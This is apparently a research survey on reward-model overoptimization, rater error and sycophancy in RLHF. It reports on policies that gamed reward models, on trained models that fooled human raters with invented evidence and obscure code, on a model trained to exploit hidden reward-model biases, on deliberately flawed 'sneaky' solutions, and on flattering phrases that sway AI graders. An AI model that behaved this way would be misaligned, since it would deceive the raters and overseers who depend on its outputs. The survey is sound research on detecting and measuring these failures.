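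If p is 1%, the gain can't exceed about 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons, or about 4.5 with a million. This hundredfold increase in labels raises the ceiling by 37%. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to let the KL budget grow with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes labels and a larger one risks overoptimization. By this rule, each additional unit of KL divergence takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

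Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. They fitted four curves to these peaks as functions of M, the number of labeled pairs. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%.

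The data clearly rule out the two faster-growing curves. They cannot distinguish √(log M) from log M for the smallest proxy, but √(log M) fits better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so datasets with more labels also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of labels.

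Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work. They tested best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning, in which they reweighted answers that the starting policy had already written. The theory would still apply with a different judge, as long as the judge's scores fitted its assumptions. If biased raters supplied the comparisons, the formula would limit the gain in rater score but not how much of that gain was rater error.

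### Random and systematic mistakes in the labels

Human raters are less consistent than a gold model, so some simulations add noise to the labels. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the lower-scoring answer sometimes won, most often when the two scores were close. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. The peak gold score still grew slowly in the same way, although the fit was slightly looser.

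Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold model. They trained proxies of 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% random label noise to represent disagreement among annotators. Each proxy then chose among as many as 12,600 answers per prompt. In some of the noisy runs, the gold score rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. Choosing among fewer answers recovered the peak, as did a softer rule that usually picks the highest-scoring answer. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold score from the start, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

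Noise of this kind is a poor model of rater error because it doesn't favor any particular kind of answer. Suppose that raters choose the worse answer in 25% of comparisons. If the mistakes are random, each rater has a 25% chance of being wrong on any pair, and a majority vote of 11 raters is wrong only about 3% of the time. But if raters are always wrong on the quarter of pairs where the worse answer cites made-up evidence, and always right on the rest, the majority vote is still wrong 25% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns to favor answers that cite made-up evidence.

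Checking the labels against correct answers would give 75% accuracy in both cases, but only the second contains rater error, meaning a gap between R_human and R*. R_human is what raters would say on average, and random slips largely cancel in an average. Random slips still make the labels less informative, so a reward model trained on a limited number of them predicts people less well, and the slips show up mainly as reward-model error. Tests with noisy labels measure how well RLHF tolerates careless raters, not whether a policy exploits them, because a policy can't learn to exploit carelessness that is unrelated to what it writes.

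Khalaf and colleagues also built in a systematic error, this time directly into a proxy. They took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the relation between proxy score and true score for those at the top of the scale, leaving the other scores exact. When only the top 5% of summaries were reversed, the softer selection rule beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50 onward. Although 95% of the scores are exact, fifty draws have a 92% chance of including at least one summary from the faulty 5%.

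They also prove that under best-of-n and a broad class of similar methods, average true quality either moves in one direction as optimization increases or reverses direction exactly once. Because the proof allows any bounded measure of quality, it covers declines caused by raters as well as those caused by the proxy, and doesn't distinguish between them. Their method for finding the turning point has the same limitation. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, and if raters supply those scores, it finds the point where the rater score is highest.

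### What several reward models have in common

One common defense is to average several reward models, in the hope that the others will offset any one model's mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this using human labels rather than labels from a gold model. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine a model's starting parameters and the order or choice of its training data. They combined five seeds for the initial training on internet text with five for the later training on labels.

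The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their differences showed under optimization. On two of the tasks, two models from different initial training runs picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. A policy optimized against one reward model therefore picks up that model's peculiarities, even when the models score alike on every standard test.

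Averaging the scores of several reward models improved the results. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model rated the best-of-n output higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected it, 87.3% with five that shared their initial training, and 90% with five that did not. Ensembles also delayed overoptimization under reinforcement learning but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for features that were much more common in the policies' answers than in the human data.

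| Feature of the answers | In the human comparisons | After training against the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's answer is in list form | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | About 50% |
| Length of Reddit summaries | Preferred summaries slightly longer | About doubled |
| Text shared with the Reddit post | Slight preference for copying | About doubled |

The row on lists shows that a shared error need not come from the raters. Raters' choices contained no overall preference for lists, yet most of the reward models in the ensemble pushed the policy toward them. The models had similar architectures and were trained on the same comparisons, and they generalized to unfamiliar answers in the same wrong direction. The cause is less clear for length and copying, because raters did lean slightly that way. The reward models may have learned a real preference and then extrapolated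 it far beyond anything the raters had seen. To find out how much of the doubling raters would approve of, someone would have to show them the doubled summaries, but Eisenstein and colleagues relied on AI evaluators for these policies.

For evaluation, they used a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and also PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen them. PaLM 2 detected more overoptimization. An evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward model it checks probably shares some of that model's errors.

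Reward models trained on the same labels also share the errors they inherit from those labels, even if their seeds, sizes or architectures differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training against a growing ensemble approaches the result of training against the gold reward if the models' errors are unbiased, and that overoptimization persists if the models share their errors. When R* is the gold reward, inherited errors violate the requirement that errors be unbiased.

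### Why agreement proves little

It would be convenient if reward models disagreed whenever they were likely to be wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows why they may not. Take J judges whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with each other. If their scores share a scale and the judges don't differ in their general leniency on a prompt, then

variance of the average score's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

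average disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer. The two quantities add up to σ², so any error the judges share remains in their average.

| Five judges | Variance of each judge's error | Correlation | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, independent errors | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
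| Large, mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Both sets of judges have the same low level of disagreement, and nobody can distinguish them by their scores alone, but the second has 46 times the error variance.

A short proof shows that, in general, detecting an error shared by every judge requires information from outside the ensemble. If we raise the assumed true quality of some answers, lower that of others, and change every judge's error by the same amount in the opposite direction, the scores and the disagreements between judges don't change. For example, if five judges give an answer a 2, its true quality may be 2, or it may be 0 and all five may have overrated it by 2.

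Fresh human judgments could reveal that all the reward models overrate lists, but detecting an error the models inherited from the raters would require a better standard than the raters' judgments, such as known correct answers.

The paper also tests ensembles on grade-school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Compared with using a single judge, averaging five raised the share of correct picks by only 2.8 points, but it reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality much more clearly.

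Most of what people ask a chatbot has no known answer, and a second AI judge is a doubtful substitute for one. Two AI judges held back as standards had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If there is only one noisy standard, its mistakes look the same as an error that all the other judges share. Two standards with unrelated mistakes would solve this problem, and a correctness check combined with a separate judge is more likely to meet that condition than two similar language models.

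### AI judges against a stronger standard

Some developers now give a language model a written list of criteria and let it award the training reward directly. One criterion might be that a medical answer names a certain side effect. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies this way on medical and science questions. They checked this judge model against a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that applied the same criteria to the same answers.

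Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the policy had just begun to get credit for and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak judge, the share rose about as much for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the main policy, which had 7 billion.

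A test on ordinary answers would have given little warning of this. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and 19.8% of the science criteria. Wrong credits made up a much larger share of the new credits because training reinforces whatever earns credit, deserved or not. In about a third of its mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in most of the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about one seventh as often.

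The experiment also has a counterpart to rater error, which is error in the criteria the judge applies. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training, once with the criteria and once without. In medicine, the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts when it did not use them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for things an answer should contain, and under 9% was for penalizing errors or unwanted content. A judge that applied these criteria perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong thing, as would a reward model that perfectly copied mistaken raters.

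A better judge helped overall. In medicine, general quality fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one. Reducing the remaining loss requires better criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that requires no panel, based on how closely the policy's normal answers resemble those it writes when it can see the criteria. The signal peaked at about the same time as the panel's score. But with the strong judges it kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the untrained policy when it judged without the criteria. Because the signal is defined by the criteria, it can't be expected to detect flaws they don't cover.

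All of these verdicts come from AI models, which may share mistakes with one another. But Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts and found that it agreed with them about as well as human graders agree with each other. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so the decline does not depend on the particular criteria used in training.

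Wording alone can also sway an AI judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases, such as flattery or appeals to authority, to mathematical solutions without changing the mathematics. Across six sets of problems, the phrases raised judges' scores for incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average, and larger judges were not much more resistant. Since the mathematics was the same in both versions of each solution, the difference in score must be an error by the judge. The study did not train a policy, so it shows a weakness that a policy could exploit but not how readily a policy would find it. Having human raters judge both versions would show whether they share the weakness.

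### A model that exploits biases on purpose

In all these experiments, policies found the errors through selection. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model on artificial documents that described the errors. The documents covered a list of reward-model biases, some from published research and others invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others on the list that it had not been trained to exploit.

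They then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them its objective. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not.

Because the biases were planted, it is clear what the model was trying to exploit. Chocolate in a soup recipe would probably impress few human raters, so fresh raters should catch this kind of behavior. However, an invented bias may not exist in any real reward model. Adding chocolate would then not raise the reward, and measurements of reward-model error and rater error would miss the failed attempt because neither error would rise. The documents described reward models, but a model could read about the habits of human raters just as easily, and the experiment does not show whether it would act on them in the same way.

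### From simulated raters to real ones

The rise and fall of the gold score carries over to human raters. Stiennon and colleagues saw it when they overtrained their summarizers, two years before Gao and colleagues published their curves. A reward model trained on human labels should also need enough varied comparisons, and many more of them as optimization increases. This need follows from selecting on an imperfect prediction, regardless of who supplied the labels.

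The sizes of the effects are less certain. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. A proxy that resembles its gold model would make some of the same mistakes, and the simulation would count these as correct. Simulations could then underestimate how far a reward model drifts from real people's judgments. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly measured less overoptimization with a related evaluator than with PaLM 2. Human raters also differ in their tastes, and their standards can shift during a project, whereas a gold model always gives the same answer the same score.

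Experiments with AI judges are most useful for showing how to study human rater error. Mahmoud and colleagues could separate a judge's mistakes from bad criteria only because they scored the same answers with the training judge, with better judges applying the same criteria, and with better judges free to ignore the criteria. The human equivalent is to score the same answers with the reward model, with ordinary raters, and against a correct solution. Human raters and AI judges may well have different weaknesses. A person with three minutes and a long passage tends to miss things for lack of time, while an AI judge can read the whole passage and still accept an answer that meets only half of what a criterion requires.

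## Experiments that put trained models before human judges

Researchers have to show a policy's answers to people to learn how it affects them, because a simulation only shows how the policy affects a model playing the rater.

### Summaries that people rejected

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes several policies trained against one early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using KL penalties of different strengths. Lowering the penalty constant from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19. The policy in this series that wrote the garbled gymnastics summary reached 250, while the project's two final policies stopped at 14 and 18.

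Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them to human-written summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and the gap kept growing. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as a human-written summary at the 99th percentile. The reward model had seen few summaries better than that, which may be why its scores became unreliable past this point.

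The growing gap between prediction and vote is reward-model error, because the reward model was supposed to predict these labelers' choices and the labelers rejected the summaries. The labelers' tastes had not changed. In most batches, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of comparison, between human-written summaries and those of a model trained only on examples, and the labelers' preference stayed roughly constant. The reward model mispredicted the raters whatever the true quality R* may be.

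The improvement under light optimization is harder to interpret, because the raters might have overrated the summaries they preferred. OpenAI reports that raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. Raters preferred the larger final policy's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. Whether that five-point difference is rater error depends on how much R* rewards brevity.

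The reward model favored length more than the raters did. Some labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred it 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. The ten-point difference on shorter edits is reward-model error, in addition to any bias toward length the raters had.

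However, low accuracy on new comparisons can be a false alarm. The next table shows how often labelers agreed with each other, and how often the larger reward model agreed with them, on pairs of summaries from the same model.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Two labelers agree | Reward model agrees with a labeler |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, before RLHF | 69% | 71% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, before RLHF | 71% | 70% |
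| 6.7 billion parameters, after RLHF | 60% | 62% |

The reward model agreed with labelers less often after RLHF, but the labelers also agreed less with one another, probably because the trained policy's summaries differed less in quality. The drop may therefore not be the start of overoptimization. The 60% figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the data can't rule out a small reward-model error. They also can't reveal an error that raises the scores of all the policy's summaries equally, since it would cancel out whenever two of them are compared.

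Stiennon and colleagues also tried to reduce rater error. Labelers had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers also checked ratings that looked wrong. On news articles, labelers gave the first three sentences of the article an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summary only 5.54. This could have been the same preference for copied text seen in the 2019 project. The researchers went through 143 cases and found 20 in which labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The labelers' ratings were therefore reasonable, and the problem was the quality of the human-written summaries used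 as references.

### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known answers so they could count the raters' mistakes. The first task uses QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. They kept two options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answers. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it. The second task uses APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem.

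The policies, which had about 7 billion parameters, learned from three different rewards.

| Setting | Training reward | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | Reward model trained on 8,525 judgments of answers and arguments | People who judged without a time limit in an earlier study of AI debate |
| Reading, general | Reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons | Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers |
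| Programming | 1 for passing the two simplest tests, 0 otherwise | A rule that imitates raters |

The programming setting had no learned reward model because there were too few human verdicts to train one. In a pilot study, raters had relied mostly on simple tests that they wrote themselves, about 2.4 per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs for passing the two tests that the starting policy's programs passed most often. This rule's verdicts correlated with the raters' at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters and higher than the 0.49 between raters and true correctness. Since the reward copies a known shortcut of the raters, this setting is closer to an inherited error built by hand. It can't show how a reward model goes wrong on unfamiliar answers.

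For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 freelancers and kept 35 after a training phase that removed people with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. Raters had three minutes for each reading question, with the whole passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice. Raters recorded how confident they were that each answer was correct, in steps of 25 percentage points, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

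| Setting | Change in approval | Error rate before and after | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts both kinds of mistake, approving a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one. The false positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase.

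Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely rose in any setting. The average gap between rater score and true quality therefore grew by about 6, 9 and 14 points, nearly as much as approval did.

The figures also show which mistakes raters made more often. If correctness did not change, the rise in approval equals the extra wrong answers approved minus the extra correct answers rejected, and the rise in the error rate equals their sum. In the programming setting, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so almost all the new mistakes were approvals of wrong programs. In the task-specific reading setting, approval rose by only 6.0 points and errors by 15.6, so out of every 100 answers, raters must have approved about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more correct ones. The policy's arguments had made its wrong answers more convincing and its correct answers somewhat less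 convincing.

The error rate rose for 71% of raters in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general setting and 90% in programming, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain of the three, with ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. Raters also kept trying. They used their full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF. In programming, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

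### How the trained policies misled people

Before RLHF, the reading policy already made up evidence, but often badly. Some of its quotations were nonsense or supported the other option, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence supported the chosen answer, and the arguments defended that answer throughout. When asked about the effects of free access to research journals, the trained policy chose the wrong option and supported it with made-up figures for the economic benefits, and a rater approved the answer because of those figures. In other cases the policy selectively quoted real lines from the passage, which is harder to catch because a rater who looks up the quotation will find it.

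The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. Raters who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all three to five of them. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first one. The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

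The raters wrote these tests after training, so the policy could not have learned them. It had learned to satisfy two easy tests for each problem, and people tend to write easy tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. A similar probe had ranked a flawed program above a sound one 99.3% of the time on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the policy trained with RLHF, the best version of the probe did little better than chance. Perhaps the sleeper agent's planted behavior left a distinct internal trace, whereas the RLHF policy had only learned a style of writing that earned reward and had no internal sign that a given program was wrong. The probe's failure fits this explanation but doesn't establish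 it, since a better probe might succeed.

A control experiment tested whether the flawed rewards caused the misleading answers. The researchers repeated the training with R* as the reward, so that a reading answer earned reward only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. They showed people the answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Since the training algorithm was the same, reinforcement learning alone can't account for the misleading answers.

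But the control replaces the whole training reward, so it shows that the flaws in R_train mattered but not whether they came from the raters' labels or from what the reward model failed to learn. In the reading task, it also removes any reward for the argument. The resulting arguments were mostly unconvincing, and raters often said they were unsure.

### The passage that the reward model never saw

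Three researchers who had planned to build on this work later examined its code and found that the reading task's reward models were never given the passage. The models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, so they could assess whether the argument sounded convincing but not whether the text supported it. An appendix table by Wen and colleagues lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

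The code cut each passage after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the policy saw only the beginning. When the critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as lacking enough information to answer the question. A policy that sees so little of the passage can seldom work out the right answer, but it can still raise its reward by arguing well for a guess. When the critics reran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting policy released with the code already chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

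They then repeated the general reading setting, this time giving both the reward model and the policy the full passage. They replaced Llama 2, which could not take in such long texts, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The policy had to reason before answering instead of afterwards. New prompts for the policy and the reward model also described a check that marks whether each quotation appears in the story.

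Accuracy now rose during training, but the critics report the rise as 36% to 70% in one passage and 49% to 72% in a footnote. Guessing between two options should produce about 50% accuracy, so 49% is the more plausible starting point. The lower figure may include unfinished responses, which the critics say became more common early in training while the policy learned the new format. The improvement was therefore either 23 or 34 points, and the smaller figure is safer to use.

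A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text explains most of the improvement. Yet the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The critics' summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or the older prompts also contributed. The run also doesn't rule out the effect on raters found in the human study, where approval rose while correctness did not improve, because that can happen without any fall in accuracy.

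The programming setting had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were longer than 384 tokens and lost their endings. The policy's programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. The critics did not rerun this setting, but they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

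The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They still regard the deception of raters as unintended, because they had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software, and that many companies can't afford to do otherwise.

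The critics partly answer this by pointing out that the human judges in the earlier debate study, who also lacked the full passage, had help, such as opposing arguments or a tool that confirmed quotations. The reward model had no such help, so it did not penalize the policy for inventing evidence. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment measures how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

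### Which error the experiment detected

The raters clearly made mistakes. They had the passage or could run the program, and Wen and colleagues compared their verdicts with known answers. Whether people approved a misleading answer doesn't depend on how the policy came to write it. The critique therefore applies to the claim that a standard training process produced the raters' errors, not to the measurement of those errors.

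In the task-specific setting, the raters' error rate was 58.5%. If about half of the trained policy's answers were correct, as guessing would produce, the raters approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than correct ones. A reward model that copied these raters perfectly, including their access to the passage, would on average have preferred the wrong answers. Theory allows for this negative covariance between approval and true quality, in which selecting for approval lowers true quality.

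The origin of the misleading style is less clear. It may not be an inherited error in the strict sense, because in the reading task different people supplied the labels and judged the answers, and they worked under different conditions. The labels came from debate judges, who had no time limit but did not have the whole text, and from Chatbot Arena users, who were mostly judging something else. The reward models may have learned from these labels to score confident, well-supported arguments highly, or they may have defaulted to doing so because they had no other basis for scoring. Either way, the raters also favored such arguments. In terms of the earlier table of three verdicts, the experiment found many wrong answers that people approved, but it did not report how the reward model scored each one.

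In the critics' rerun, the reward model had access to the story and favored correct answers often enough for the policy to learn to give them. This result is evidence about the training reward and does not make the raters any more reliable. With the whole passage and no time limit, the repaired reward model may have judged the answers better than the raters would have. If so, some of its errors in predicting their verdicts corrected their mistakes.

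The rerun covered one of the three settings and included no human raters. Nearly 30% of the policy's answers were still wrong after training, and nobody has shown them to people. They might be harmless failures that a rater would notice at once, or they might be the most persuasive wrong answers, since they survived training against a better-informed judge. Raters could also do better overall because correct answers became so much more common, even if each wrong answer was harder to catch.

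Few human studies in 2025 or 2026 seem to have addressed this question. Most of the related human experiments that Wen and colleagues discuss are older and differ in an important way. In one on sycophancy, for example, the prompt told the model to deceive people, so the experiment can't show what training produces unprompted.

### Answers trained to fool a small model

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to fool a smaller one, then tested whether people were fooled too. The larger model, the "prover", writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the smaller one, the "verifier", scores them. In the main runs, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute.

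The verifier learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. Its labels came from known answers rather than human preferences, so it could not inherit raters' mistakes. If the verifier and people still accept the same incorrect solutions, their shared weakness has another cause. For example, both may miss a small error in a long, orderly solution.

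In each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then trained a prover against it. The prompt gave the prover one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did so. Because the sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw, this role measures how well a policy can deceive a judge when told to, an instruction that RLHF does not normally include.

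The early sneaky solutions were absurd. One answered a question about unsold lemonade with several paragraphs about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's state of mind. The verifier scored it highly, though any person would presumably reject it. A later solution answered a problem about two people sharing the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of wall, where a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It was tidy and explained every step, but it gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons needed from three to four, and each person's share from $75 to $100.

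The lemonade answer fools only the verifier, while the paint answer could also fool a person in a hurry. Training the verifier on old tricks removed the crude ones, and the remaining tricks were more like those that people miss. The same might happen with a reward model. As developers correct the errors that people can easily see, a larger share of the remaining errors should be ones that people also make, even if the total number falls.

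The evidence that people missed more of the later flaws is weak. Kirchner and colleagues found that raters judged the sneaky solutions fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds, but this was a pilot study with ten people, who had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, and the researchers call the study potentially flawed. GPT-4's assessment is consistent with the drop in accuracy. It still found at least one clear flaw in the later solutions, but it rated the rest of the steps as sounder than before.

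The same pilot included a version much closer to RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned role and earned the verifier's score whether its solution was right or wrong. Each round of training continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. The verifier generally became harder to exploit over successive rounds, but the human judges' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. There were only ten judges, which might have been too few to detect a modest effect.

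Kirchner and colleagues designed their main study more carefully. They collected 15,983 judgments from 75 raters, and later excluded four raters who did no better than chance. Raters had 45 seconds per problem and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in random order. The solutions came from the starting model, the helpful prover and a model trained only to reach the correct final answer, and none were sneaky solutions.

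That last model became much better at mathematics, but raters became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. It had begun to solve each problem in several ways within one answer, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. Raters' accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably.

In the control that Wen and colleagues ran, the training reward was correctness, so R_train equaled R* and the total gap was zero. Raters still made more mistakes after training, although the wrong solutions they approved earned no reward. Raters can get worse at judging a policy that isn't rewarded for misleading them, so a rising rater error rate does not by itself prove exploitation, and the control is essential to their case. The false positive rate rose much less in the control than under the flawed rewards, so garbled or unfamiliar output explains only part of the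 effect.

Some of the raters' mistakes in the mathematics study may not be mistakes. The researchers told raters to judge the whole solution, but counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. They would therefore have marked a rater wrong for rejecting a muddled argument that ended in the right answer.

The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, raters assessed them as accurately as the starting model's. The prover also solved many more problems than the starting model, though fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. The raters had no more time or skill than before, so they made fewer errors because training had changed the solutions they read.

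## Sycophancy in preference data and reward models

Some sycophancy may well arise because raters prefer answers that agree with the user, which is the cause many accounts give. A reward model can also favor agreement that its raters would have rejected, and a language model can become sycophantic at a stage of training that involves neither raters nor a reward model.

A study can separate these cases with prompts in which the user states a false belief. Each prompt needs two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Several raters choose between the answers, the reward model scores both, and factual accuracy determines which is better.

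| Raters prefer | Reward model prefers | What this points to |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agreement | Rater error, probably inherited by the reward model |
| Correction | Agreement | Reward-model error |
| Agreement | Correction | Rater error that earns the policy nothing |
| Correction | Correction | Neither, so any sycophancy in the policy has another cause |

None of the studies below fills in this table pair by pair, but several measure two or all three of the ingredients.

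### Convincing agreement against corrections

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first full attempt to trace sycophancy to preference data and reward models. They began by confirming that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. For example, when a user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

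They then looked for a cause in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices between two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and closeness to the user's beliefs. Each feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. They estimated a weight for each feature by regression, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the weighted sum of the features in place of the difference in reward.

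The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic trained on the same data. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

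This is evidence about raters, because the calculation doesn't use a reward model. But the formula gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong, so the weight would be positive even if raters valued agreement only when the user was right.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty using Claude 2's estimates of how likely each was to be true. They wrote bare corrections ("I don't think that's right") and had a model write corrections with an explanation. For the sycophantic answers, they told the model to argue persuasively for the misconception, sampled 4,096 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

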